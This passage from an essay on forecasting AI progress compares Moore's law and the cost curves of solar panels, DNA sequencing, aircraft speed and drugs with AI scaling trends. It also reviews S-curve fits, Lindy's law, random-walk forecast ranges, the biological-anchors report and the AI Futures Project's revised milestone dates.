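| Cost per transistor | Halved about every 1.4 years from 1965 to 2015 | Rising with the newest manufacturing processes |
| Clock speed | Rose more than 200-fold from 1985 to 2004 | Almost flat for twenty years |
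| Energy per operation | Fell to about a third with each full Dennard step | Still falling; Epoch AI put AI chips' gain in efficiency at 28% a year |
| Computing per dollar | Rose with cheaper and faster transistors | Up about 49% a year for AI chips |

The number of components doubled about 23 times in the 51 years from 1975, when it was 32,000, to Rubin. That is one doubling every 2.2 years, close to the pace of Moore's law, but part of the growth now comes from joining pieces of silicon together. Density is growing much more slowly. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, plans for each step to raise overall density by a factor of 1.07 to 1.2. At 1.2 times every two years, density would take almost eight years to double.

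The cost per transistor fell for so long because the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon hardly changed. Factories got more working chips from each wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, and they moved to larger wafers. The machines that print the circuits became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast. Mack reports that by 2015 the cost per area had been rising by about 10% a year for a decade, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25% a year. The cost per transistor was therefore still falling by about 17% a year, but he thought it might soon start to rise.

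It now seems to have done so. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, finds that the cost of a given area of wafer is rising faster than density. Inflation alone can cause this. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* points out that 4% annual inflation adds 8.2% to costs over two years, more than a 7% gain in density can offset. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip costs about $5.40 with TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 with A16, which should reach volume production in 2027. Bajarin made these estimates for investors from incomplete data, and is more confident that the cost is rising than about the exact figures.

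Even as transistors get more expensive, computing per dollar can keep improving, because designers get more computing out of each transistor. Nvidia's Rubin chip has about 1.6 times as many transistors as its predecessor, Blackwell, but trains models 3.5 times as fast. Designers have given more of the chip to the arithmetic that AI needs, and have moved to less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to multiply. The gains from lower precision can't go on for long. Nvidia already quotes Rubin's speed for four-bit numbers, and the number of bits can be halved at most twice more.

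### What kept the doubling going

Making a chip takes many steps, with machines and materials from different companies, and a change to one step can require changes to several others. The companies have to plan these changes years ahead without knowing exactly what the others are doing. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that Moore's law solved this problem by giving everyone the same target. The industry wrote it into a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, with goals for almost every part of the process. A company developing a new light source could assume that the makers of chemicals and masks would be ready for the same transistor size at about the same time.

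The forecast then became partly self-fulfilling, because each company believed that its competitors would keep to the schedule and so had to keep to it as well. Hutcheson quotes Carver Mead, who coined the term "Moore's law", as saying that it is "really about people's belief in the future" and their willingness to work for it. But belief can't be the whole explanation, because chip makers wanted faster clocks just as much as more transistors, and current leakage still stopped clock speeds from rising.

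Keeping to the schedule also took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. At that rate, the number of researchers had to grow by about 7% a year, so each doubling needed about 14% more of them than the one before.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on an earlier version of the research, objects to taking exponential growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, one more doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by density added, researchers have become far more productive. That is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but Bloom's measure is the useful one for extending the trend, because it shows how much effort it takes to keep density growing exponentially.

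According to MIT Technology Review, the 2015 edition of the industry's roadmap predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical. The forecast was roughly right that smaller transistors would stop getting cheaper, but wrong about when shrinking would end. TSMC still plans to shrink transistors in 2029, and Bajarin thinks this is because AI companies will pay for better chips even when each transistor costs more. Without AI, he thinks progress at the leading edge would have hit a much harder limit.

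Better chips support AI progress, but AI spending now pays for much of the improvement in chips. A collapse in that spending would slow both trends, so an argument from Moore's law to continued AI progress cannot treat them as two independent reasons for confidence.

### What kind of law it is

Mody sets out two opposing views of Moore's law. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the pace is inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. The historian David Brock compares it to a law passed by Congress, which the industry adopted because it was useful for coordination. Mody himself thinks it most resembles an economic law, such as supply and demand. Materials limit what is possible, but the regularity comes from what many people do, including things they do because they believe in the law. Mody's view fits the record best. If Kelly were right,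 it would be hard to see why keeping up the trend took 18 times as many researchers. Brock's comparison doesn't explain why the industry could keep its schedule for transistors but not for clock speed.

Moore's law does poorly on the four tests for a law. Its constant changed in 1975, and transistor counts then doubled about every 18 months on memory chips but every two years on microprocessors. As Mody observes, people have also kept redefining the law to keep it accurate, much as Lange's runner adds conditions to his four-minute mile. Dennard's rules explain why smaller transistors were better, but no theory gives a doubling time of two years. Nobody knew the range in which the trend would hold, and even the industry's roadmap was wrong about its end. The trend also depended on people's work. It was still an excellent guide for planning over fifty years, so a trend can fail these tests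 and be useful.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Moore's law | AI scaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of record | 61 years | About 6 years for language-model scaling laws and 7 for METR's time horizons |
| Range covered | Almost 10 orders of magnitude in transistors per chip | 8 orders of magnitude of compute in Kaplan's law, or over 15 of effective compute by Aschenbrenner's count |
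| Limiting physics | Leakage limit known about 30 years ahead | No agreed limit above the fitted irreducible loss |
| Growth in effort | About 7% more researchers a year | About 3.5 times the cost of a leading training run each year |

The ranges in the table measure different things, since transistors per chip are an output of the chip industry and compute is an input to AI development. The loss fell only about 2.5-fold over Kaplan's eight orders of magnitude of compute.

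Moore's law is most like the growth of training compute, because both are trends over time that people sustain by spending. The link from compute to loss is more like Dennard's rules, which relate a transistor's size to its speed and energy use regardless of the year. But Dennard's team derived its rules from the physics of transistors and could see from the same physics where the rules would fail. Theories of neural scaling don't yet show where the link from compute to loss would fail.

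The comparison makes AI scaling look more secure than it is, because growth in AI spending has to slow far sooner than growth in chip research did. An industry can add 7% more researchers a year for decades. But if the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion in ten years, roughly a quarter of what the world now produces annually. AI companies also have no shared roadmap, and a transistor is a much clearer unit than a point on a capability index.

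In other respects the comparison makes AI progress look too fragile. Chip makers had to work around a limit set by temperature and the charge of an electron, and no comparable limit is known for what an AI system can do. AI developers can also switch to another way of improving a model when one stalls. OpenAI's models kept gaining abilities for almost three years while their pretraining loss barely moved, much as useful computing kept growing after clock speeds stopped rising. A forecast of computing progress made in 2005 from clock speed alone would have been far too low.

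AI might also do more of the research that sustains its own progress. Chips had some of this feedback too. Moore suggested in 1965 that automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Even so, the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold. Design software did only part of an engineer's job, so this history is weak evidence about AI that can write code, run experiments and choose the next one. But it shows that engineers can use a technology to improve that same technology for fifty years without further improvement becoming easier.

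## Other technology trends that held, bent or sped up

Moore's law is famous partly because it lasted, so it is a biased sample of one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar power, aluminium and beer. They used every series they could find that kept the same unit throughout and had at least ten years of data without a gap. The longest covered 39 years.

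They then tested six formulas for how inflation-adjusted unit costs change. The best known is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under this law, unit cost is a power law of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made.

For each technology and every possible starting year, Nagy's team fitted each formula to the data up to that year and compared its predictions with what happened later.

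| Formula | What the cost depends on | Forecasting record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best, by a small margin |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | About as good |
| Exponential decline | The date | Close behind, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current production | Worse over long periods |
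| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and the date | Fitted past data well but predicted badly |

Some technologies were far more predictable than others. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### Why two different laws give the same forecasts

Wright's law and exponential decline make very different claims about the world. Under Wright's law, costs fall because people make more of something, whereas exponential decline needs only the passage of time. But the two are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. Wright's law gives the cost y as

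y = B x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants. If x grows exponentially, then x = x₀e^(rt), and substituting this gives

y = B x₀^(−w) e^(−wrt).

This is an exponential decline at the rate wr. Nagy's team found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and that the measured rates of decline were close to wr.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give figures for solar panels over 41 years. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years (growth rate r = 0.318), and each doubling cut the price by 23% (experience exponent w = 0.38), so the price fell about 11% a year. The cut per doubling varies a lot between technologies. In the same data it was about 5% for wind turbines and 44% for transistors.

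The two laws give different forecasts when production stops growing. If solar manufacturers made the same number of panels every year from now on, cumulative production would take 3.1 years to double, then 6.3 years to double again, then 12.6. Under Wright's law, each doubling cuts the price by 23%, so three cuts would take 22 years. If the decline depended on time rather than cumulative production, the same three cuts would take six and a half years.

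Nagy's data contain too few cases of this kind to show which law is right. Lafond and colleagues explain that such cases are rare because cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. One bad year barely changes the running total. They also warn that causation may run the other way, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

AI developers are in a better position here, because they can vary a model's compute independently of the date. But the comparison also suggests that forecasters should be wary of any AI trend plotted against time, because a long period of steady exponential growth in inputs makes a trend look as if it depended only on time.

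### What the 62 technologies leave out

The sample favours technologies that have improved, because people publish cost curves mostly for those. Lafond and colleagues say that their own data, which largely overlap with Nagy's, came from such publications. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. The costs of the other 53 fell by anywhere from about 1% a year for carbon black, a filler used in tyres, to 57% a year for DNA sequencing.

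Farmer and Lafond found several clear changes in trend, but these changes were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. This moderately supports extending trends for technologies that are already improving.

The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades official and industry cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) notes that reactor costs have also risen globally.

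A bigger problem with applying this record to AI is that nearly all of these series measure the cost of making the same thing again, such as a kilogram of aluminium, while the arrival premise is about AI doing things that no AI could do before. So the 62 technologies are good evidence that a dangerous ability would get cheaper once some model had it, but much weaker evidence that the ability will appear. Aircraft speed is a closer comparison for whether it will appear, because it measures what the best machine can do.

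### Solar panels

A solar panel able to produce one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, according to Farmer and Lafond, so the inflation-adjusted price had fallen by a factor of more than 2,300. The price had dropped by about 10% a year since 1980.

*The momentum of the solar energy transition* attributes this partly to the simple, modular design of panels, which lets factories make huge numbers of identical ones and learn from each batch. Panels also benefited from advances in the computer industry. The rest of a solar installation has improved more slowly, so the price of solar electricity has fallen less than the price of panels.

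Solar panel prices rose for a few years in the 2000s, mainly because materials became more expensive, and then fell again. Forecasters underestimated how many panels people would install. In 2018 the baseline scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose projections many governments use, showed yearly installations declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024.

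A study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that they got total energy demand largely right but greatly underestimated solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that the errors followed a pattern, in which each new outlook started from the latest, higher figure for installations and then assumed that they would stay at about that level.

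In the IEA's defence, its baseline included only policies that governments had adopted or announced, so it was never a pure forecast, and new policies explain some of the gap. The agency raised its forecast for renewable growth by 76% between 2020 and 2022. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* reports that the IEA attributed the last and largest of these revisions to new policies and worries about energy security.

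But policy surprises alone would not produce errors in the same direction for so long. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests that modellers relied on outdated data, left out learning curves, and set limits on how cheap or widespread solar could become. A model with such limits could only show the trend flattening.

Simple curves would probably have predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues, in which projections from cost curves were more accurate than experts' estimates.

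### DNA sequencing

The fall in DNA sequencing costs sped up suddenly and later slowed down. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a 190,000-fold drop. If the cost had halved every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, it would have dropped about 1,300-fold.

The figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which dates the break to January 2008. Its sequencing centres switched that month from the Sanger method, which reads fairly long stretches of DNA, to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once.

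The new machines needed more data but were so much cheaper that they replaced the older method. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the older method produced reads of 500 to 600 letters, and that the institute assumed it had to cover each part of the genome 6 times. The main new machines produced shorter reads of 75 to 150 letters, so it assumed each part had to be covered 30 times. For a genome of 3 billion letters, the raw sequence needed therefore rose from 18 billion letters to 90 billion.

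The newer figures are also for an easier job, because they assume a finished human genome is available as a guide for ordering the fragments. So the curve combines figures for two somewhat different products, much as the ECI combines benchmarks from different years.

By 2010 the cost of sequencing a genome was under $40,000, so it had halved every nine or ten months since 2001. From then until 2022 it halved about every 22 months. Physics Today wrote in 2010 that the cost seemed to be falling tenfold a year, and reported a speaker's prediction that the $1,000 genome would arrive within a couple of years. At tenfold a year it would have taken about nineteen months, but it took around five years. The speaker was right that the cost would keep falling, but the rate during the steepest decline was a poor guide to the rate afterward.

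The speed-up came from a new technology. *The future of sequencing* (Greenleaf and Sidow, 2014) credits much of the progress to the NHGRI, which had paid companies and laboratories to work towards a $100,000 genome and then a $1,000 one. The cause of the slowdown is less certain. The switch to the new technology could happen only once, and by 2014 one company, Illumina, had close to a monopoly, which may have reduced the pressure to cut prices.

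Sequencing has nevertheless kept getting cheaper. In October 2026 the sequencing-machine maker Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a system intended to bring the cost to $60. That isn't directly comparable with the NHGRI's figures, which include labour, equipment and overheads. They also leave out most of the work of interpreting a genome. As one step gets cheaper, the steps around it account for more of the total cost. Greenleaf and Sidow observed, for example, that preparing samples was fast becoming more expensive than sequencing them.

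*The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends, such as Moore's law, as a series of overlapping S-curves. Each curve represents one technology, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. On this view, the trend lasts as long as somebody has the next technology ready in time.

### Aircraft speed

Aircraft speeds followed the same pattern until there was no new engine technology to continue it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* traces the air speed record through three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers and then turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits and a faster one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, set the record that still stands.

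Physics made higher speeds expensive but not impossible. The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, had flown about twice as fast in 1967 after a bomber carried it into the air. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better.

Airliner speeds levelled off even earlier. Passenger jets cruise at roughly 900 kilometres an hour today, about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. At a given air density, drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster takes about 21% more fuel per kilometre. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form and drag rises much more steeply.

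Engineers were able to take airliners past the sound barrier. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and its sonic boom made it unwelcome over land (the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973), so it had few profitable routes.

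The benefit of extra speed was also shrinking. Doubling the speed of a seven-hour flight saves three and a half hours, but doubling it again saves less than two.

Many experts did not expect this. Boeing designed the 747 so that airlines could convert it to carry freight, partly because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over passenger travel. Astral Codex Ten argues that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. That may be true, but such people are much easier to identify after the event.

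Whether air travel kept advancing depends on the measure. Airliners now use far less fuel per passenger than early jets did, and many more people can afford to fly. But the fastest airliners today are slower than in the late 1970s, when Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours.

### New drugs

The fall in drug approvals per research dollar that Thorstad reports was steady, at about 40-fold over fifty years, or a halving roughly every nine years. The number of drugs approved each year stayed fairly stable because companies kept spending more, so approval counts alone would not have shown the decline.

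In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues called this "Eroom's law", which is "Moore" spelled backwards. They partly blamed regulators, who had tended to demand more evidence of safety over the years. Another cause was the industry's own success, because a new drug for high blood pressure, for example, has to improve on existing ones, many of which are good and cheap.

This problem differs somewhat from Thorstad's fishing pond, where the easiest fish are gone. In Scannell's version, plenty of fish may be left, but nobody will pay for one unless it is better than all those already caught.

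Drug research shows why looking only at inputs can mislead. Chemists in the 2000s could make and test far more compounds than chemists in the 1950s, and many people in the industry expected the improved tools to yield more new drugs. The tools sped up the early stages of research, but companies still had to test each drug on patients for years, and most candidates failed.

The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, but it is too early to say that the trend has reversed. Meanwhile, medicine kept advancing. Old drugs remain in use when new ones arrive, so the stock of treatments grew even as each addition became more expensive. The age-adjusted death rate from heart disease in the United States has fallen by more than half since the 1960s, thanks to drugs, surgery and less smoking.

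### Which of these causes could bend AI progress

Aircraft stopped getting faster because the next step cost more than anyone would pay, and of the causes that stopped other trends, this one is the most likely to apply to AI. The cost of a leading training run has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and customers' spending can't keep up with that for long. However, each further increase in flight speed saves less time, while an AI that can finish a month's work unaided may be worth much more than four that can each finish a week's. Companies could therefore have good reasons to keep paying for longer than airlines did, if the abilities are useful outside benchmarks.

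Both explanations of the drug trend could also apply to AI. Ideas for better training methods may get harder to find, as they did for chips. AI developers also compete with their own past products, since distillation and falling prices make last year's abilities cheaper to buy. If most customers decide that a cheap model is good enough, the next expensive one will be harder to finance. That hasn't happened so far, judging by the leading companies' rapid revenue growth.

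Governments could restrict AI as they restricted supersonic flight, by making the product hard to sell. Such rules reduce the money available for research, but they work slowly against a danger that can arise within the company developing the AI. An AI company can use an unreleased model to do its research, whereas a drug company gains little from a medicine it can't sell.

AI could also repeat the history of DNA sequencing, where a change of method produced a burst of progress that later faded. Large-scale RL is the obvious candidate for such a change. If it explains most of the acceleration since 2024, the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's data may be as temporary as the tenfold yearly fall in sequencing costs that Physics Today described in 2010. Sequencing kept improving afterwards at about the pace of Moore's law, so even this comparison suggests a delay in dangerous abilities rather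 than a permanent stop.

Testing on people slows drug research much more than it would slow AI, because AI developers can run millions of automated tests in the time a drug company needs for one trial. The delay would matter mainly for abilities that a program can't check, such as persuasion.

The physical causes apply least to AI, which has no known equivalent of drag or shock waves. Limits on electricity and on communication between chips restrict how large a training run can be, but developers can still get better results from a run of the same size.

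## Forecasting when a trend will bend

Exponential growth always ends. Bacteria run out of food, epidemics run out of people to infect, and a cost that grows 3.5-fold a year eventually exceeds what anyone can pay. Few people who extrapolate AI trends would deny this, but they disagree about when growth will end. The fact that it must end is equally consistent with a stall next year and a stall after another millionfold increase.

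### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that after t years it is 2ᵗ. An S-curve with the same start, almost the same early growth and a ceiling L follows

y = L / (1 + (L − 1)/2ᵗ).

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
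| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 91,294 | 999 |

After five years, the lowest curve is only 3% below the exponential. No measure of AI ability is precise enough to detect so small a gap. For example, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how close the quantity is to its ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is 10% lower than at the start, and at half the ceiling it is 50% lower. By then only one doubling remains, so the slowdown becomes obvious when little growth is left to forecast. To predict the bend earlier, a forecaster has to know the ceiling from some other source. In an epidemic, for example, the ceiling is the number of people who could be infected, which can be estimated from the size of the population.

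### The Wharton S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani tried to find the bend in METR's data by fitting an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had earlier fitted an S-curve with a midpoint far in the future. The new fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

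GPT-5 came out two months after that midpoint with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so this curve could not rise much above four and a half hours. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that the next model released after the analysis was far off the curve. Even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling.

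The curve had fitted past data very well, but Ge's team measured errors in minutes, while METR measures them in logarithms of minutes. In minutes, a 10% miss on GPT-5 counts over a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. So the newest few models determined almost all of the curve's shape. A few points in a roughly straight line look just like the middle of an S-curve.

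The paper's claims were more modest than this failure suggests. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible, but said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. Their second model treats an AI system's horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for its base abilities and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its midpoint, and finally levels off.

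This second model put the midpoint for base abilities in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast matched METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattened, so Opus 4.6 did not refute it. Growth since July is evidence against it, because METR's doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months by November. Ge's team allowed that a new breakthrough could keep growth going, but unless somebody says beforehand what counts as a breakthrough, any failure to flatten could be attributed to one.

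Alexander puts the Wharton curve in a "hall of fame" with two other sets of forecasts that predicted a bend too soon, the solar projections and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off. He chose these cases to make a point, and forecasters have also made the opposite mistake, as in the 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026.

### The equal-duration rule

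Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. For someone who doesn't understand that process, he proposes a default known as Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has.

The reasoning treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. Suppose the trend has lasted 7 years. It will last at least 2 more if its total life is over 9 years, which means that less than 7/9 of that life has passed. If every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is 7/9, or 78%. That leaves Alexander's 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. In general, a trend that has lasted t years survives another s years with probability

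t / (t + s).

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Alexander says he is assuming a Pareto distribution and doesn't know what that would mean for AI. With this exponent, the median remaining life is seven years but the mean is infinite. If "on average" refers to the mean, the exponent has to be 2, and the survival probability becomes (7/9)², or about 60%.

The starting date matters even more. Alexander counts from 2019, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary start for the scaling era. But he also words the rule as a prediction of when a trend will change shape, and tells readers to use "the amount of time since the last change". That would start the count in 2024, when the time-horizon trend had last changed, around the time of the first reasoning models.

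| Start of the trend | Years by May 2026 | Exponent | Chance that it ends within two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image recognition breakthrough, 2012 | 14 | 1 | 13% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 1 | 22% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 2 | 40% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 | 1 | 55% |

The last row gives the chance of a change in either direction, and the change that followed was a further acceleration. So the rule does not give a single probability of a stall.

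People also don't start watching a trend at a random point. Most started paying attention to AI after it had become impressive, which could be early or late in the trend. They also know something about the process. Anyone who knows how fast training costs have been growing has a reason to expect spending growth, at least, to slow sooner than the rule implies. Alexander could reply that this person is modelling the process, which is what he asks sceptics to do. His rule works best as a challenge to people who are sure that a bend is close but can't say why.

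In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, which continues an earlier reply to Alexander, Matt Runchey asks why people don't demand that modelers state in advance what would prove their models wrong. A forecast of a 22% chance of a stall fails this test, because neither a stall nor two more years of growth would contradict it. Runchey makes the same complaint about METR's exponential trend, since METR has not said which observations would make it abandon the exponential rather than adjust the doubling time.

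His suggested alternative comes from the physicist Didier Sornette, who uses it to study financial bubbles. Applied to METR's data, it would say roughly that

log h = A + (T − t)ᵐ (B + D cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)),

where h is the time horizon and T is a date at which the trend must break. If m is 1 and D is zero, this is an ordinary exponential. If m is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up towards T, with pauses and spurts that come closer and closer together. The model fails if T passes without a break, if m falls outside that range, or if the spurts don't appear.

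Runchey has not fitted this formula, and he says METR's series is too short to estimate its seven constants. He has promised to drop the idea if a competent fit within a year goes against it. He is right to ask forecasters to say what would prove them wrong, but a formula this flexible is a doubtful way to do that. An ordinary exponential forecast can do it more simply by giving a range for each future date.

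### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond derived such ranges from the cost records of 53 improving technologies. They let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost and assume that

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Each year adds an average step μ and a random shock n with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves every later value worse than it would have been. If a forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error t years ahead is proportional to

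K² (t + t²/m).

The t term comes from future shocks. The t²/m term comes from the error in the estimated average step, which the forecast repeats every year. With seven years of data, the two terms are equal in a forecast seven years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 6,391 forecasts. Each forecast used only the six years of data up to some past year and predicted up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the formula that allowed for these runs matched the errors well. Lafond and colleagues later found that forecasts based on cumulative production usually missed in the same direction as forecasts based on the date, and by a similar amount.

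Forecast ranges are wide even for a steady trend. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year for 33 years, and Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The same method can give a rough range for METR's time horizon. The record covers about seven years, so m is 7. Doubling every seven months makes μ about 1.19 in natural logarithms. K is harder to estimate, because developers release models at irregular intervals. But Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, so K can be estimated from the pace of improvement. Their two fitted lines give values of about 0.57 and 0.92 at this pace. Both are extrapolations, since even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved more slowly. METR's points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which is evidence for the lower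 value.

For a forecast two years ahead, t + t²/m is 2 + 4/7, or about 2.6, and allowing for runs of good and bad years raises it to about 3.7. With K at 0.57, the 80% range extends a factor of 4.8 above and below the central forecast. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early 2026, the central forecast for early 2028 is about 130 hours, with a range from 27 to 620 hours. With K at 0.92, the range is about 10 to 1,600 hours. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the 12-hour starting point.

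A factor of 4.8 is a little over two doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the long-run pace. A forecaster who names a single year for a milestone two years away is therefore being more precise than this trend supports, even if everyone agrees on the horizon the milestone requires.

The choice of slope affects the forecast more than the noise does. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 1,200 hours in early 2028, which is above the top of the narrower range. The formula holds the slope, μ, constant, so it would treat the recent speed-up as chance variation. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more history, up to the 16 years they could test, which favours the long-run slope. In AI, however, forecasters who relied on the long-run slope after 2024 predicted slower progress than occurred.

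Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method for estimating horizons doesn't use release dates. The exponential is therefore a pattern METR found in the data, with no underlying theory to predict which slope should continue.

### The record of "biological anchors"

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the most influential early attempt to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra made several guesses at the effective compute needed to train such a system. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one from all the computation that animal brains did during evolution. She averaged the guesses, estimated how fast effective compute would grow, and got a date in the 2050s.

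Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces most of the error to Cotra's forecast of growth in effective compute. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the rate she expected and under ten at the actual rate. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but she expected better algorithms to add about 30% a year, and they added about 200%.

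Her main source on algorithmic progress was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress than this, partly because researchers could aim directly at such a narrow test. Without that adjustment, her total would have been about 4.7-fold a year, still less than half the true figure. Later work showed that measured progress depends heavily on the task, and is slow on easy tasks where researchers have already found the simplest improvements.

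Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. She had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the report for this kind of overconfidence, because it used single values where it should have used ranges.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach. He thought averaging guesses about a process nobody understood would not give a meaningful number. He also expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find better ones sooner, so the forecast date should be earlier.

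Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit. He thinks the change of method Yudkowsky predicted never came, since progress has mostly followed compute, but that Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date was right. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* gives Yudkowsky much more credit. It counts the use of extra compute while answering as the kind of change he meant, and notes that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier numbered GPT models used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. A commenter there replies that the extra compute used while answering soon costs more than hiring people, so it doesn't change the long-run picture much.

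The jump from GPT-4o to o1 supports Yudkowsky's defenders on this point, because it was a large gain with no improvement in pretraining loss, and a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed it. But Yudkowsky gave no date of his own, so nobody can score his forecast and Cotra's in the same way. Measurements showed that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but Alexander judges her date largely by comparing it with newer forecasts, which could themselves be wrong.

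In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had defended the report as a way to set limits on the date. That reading fits Yudkowsky's argument. If researchers can look for alternatives to a known route, the date that route implies is closer to a latest date than to a best guess, provided nobody stops the research.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

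The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts in public, and the milestones it forecasts differ slightly. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is harder to build, because a company would have to prefer it to the world's best human researchers.

| Forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
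| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

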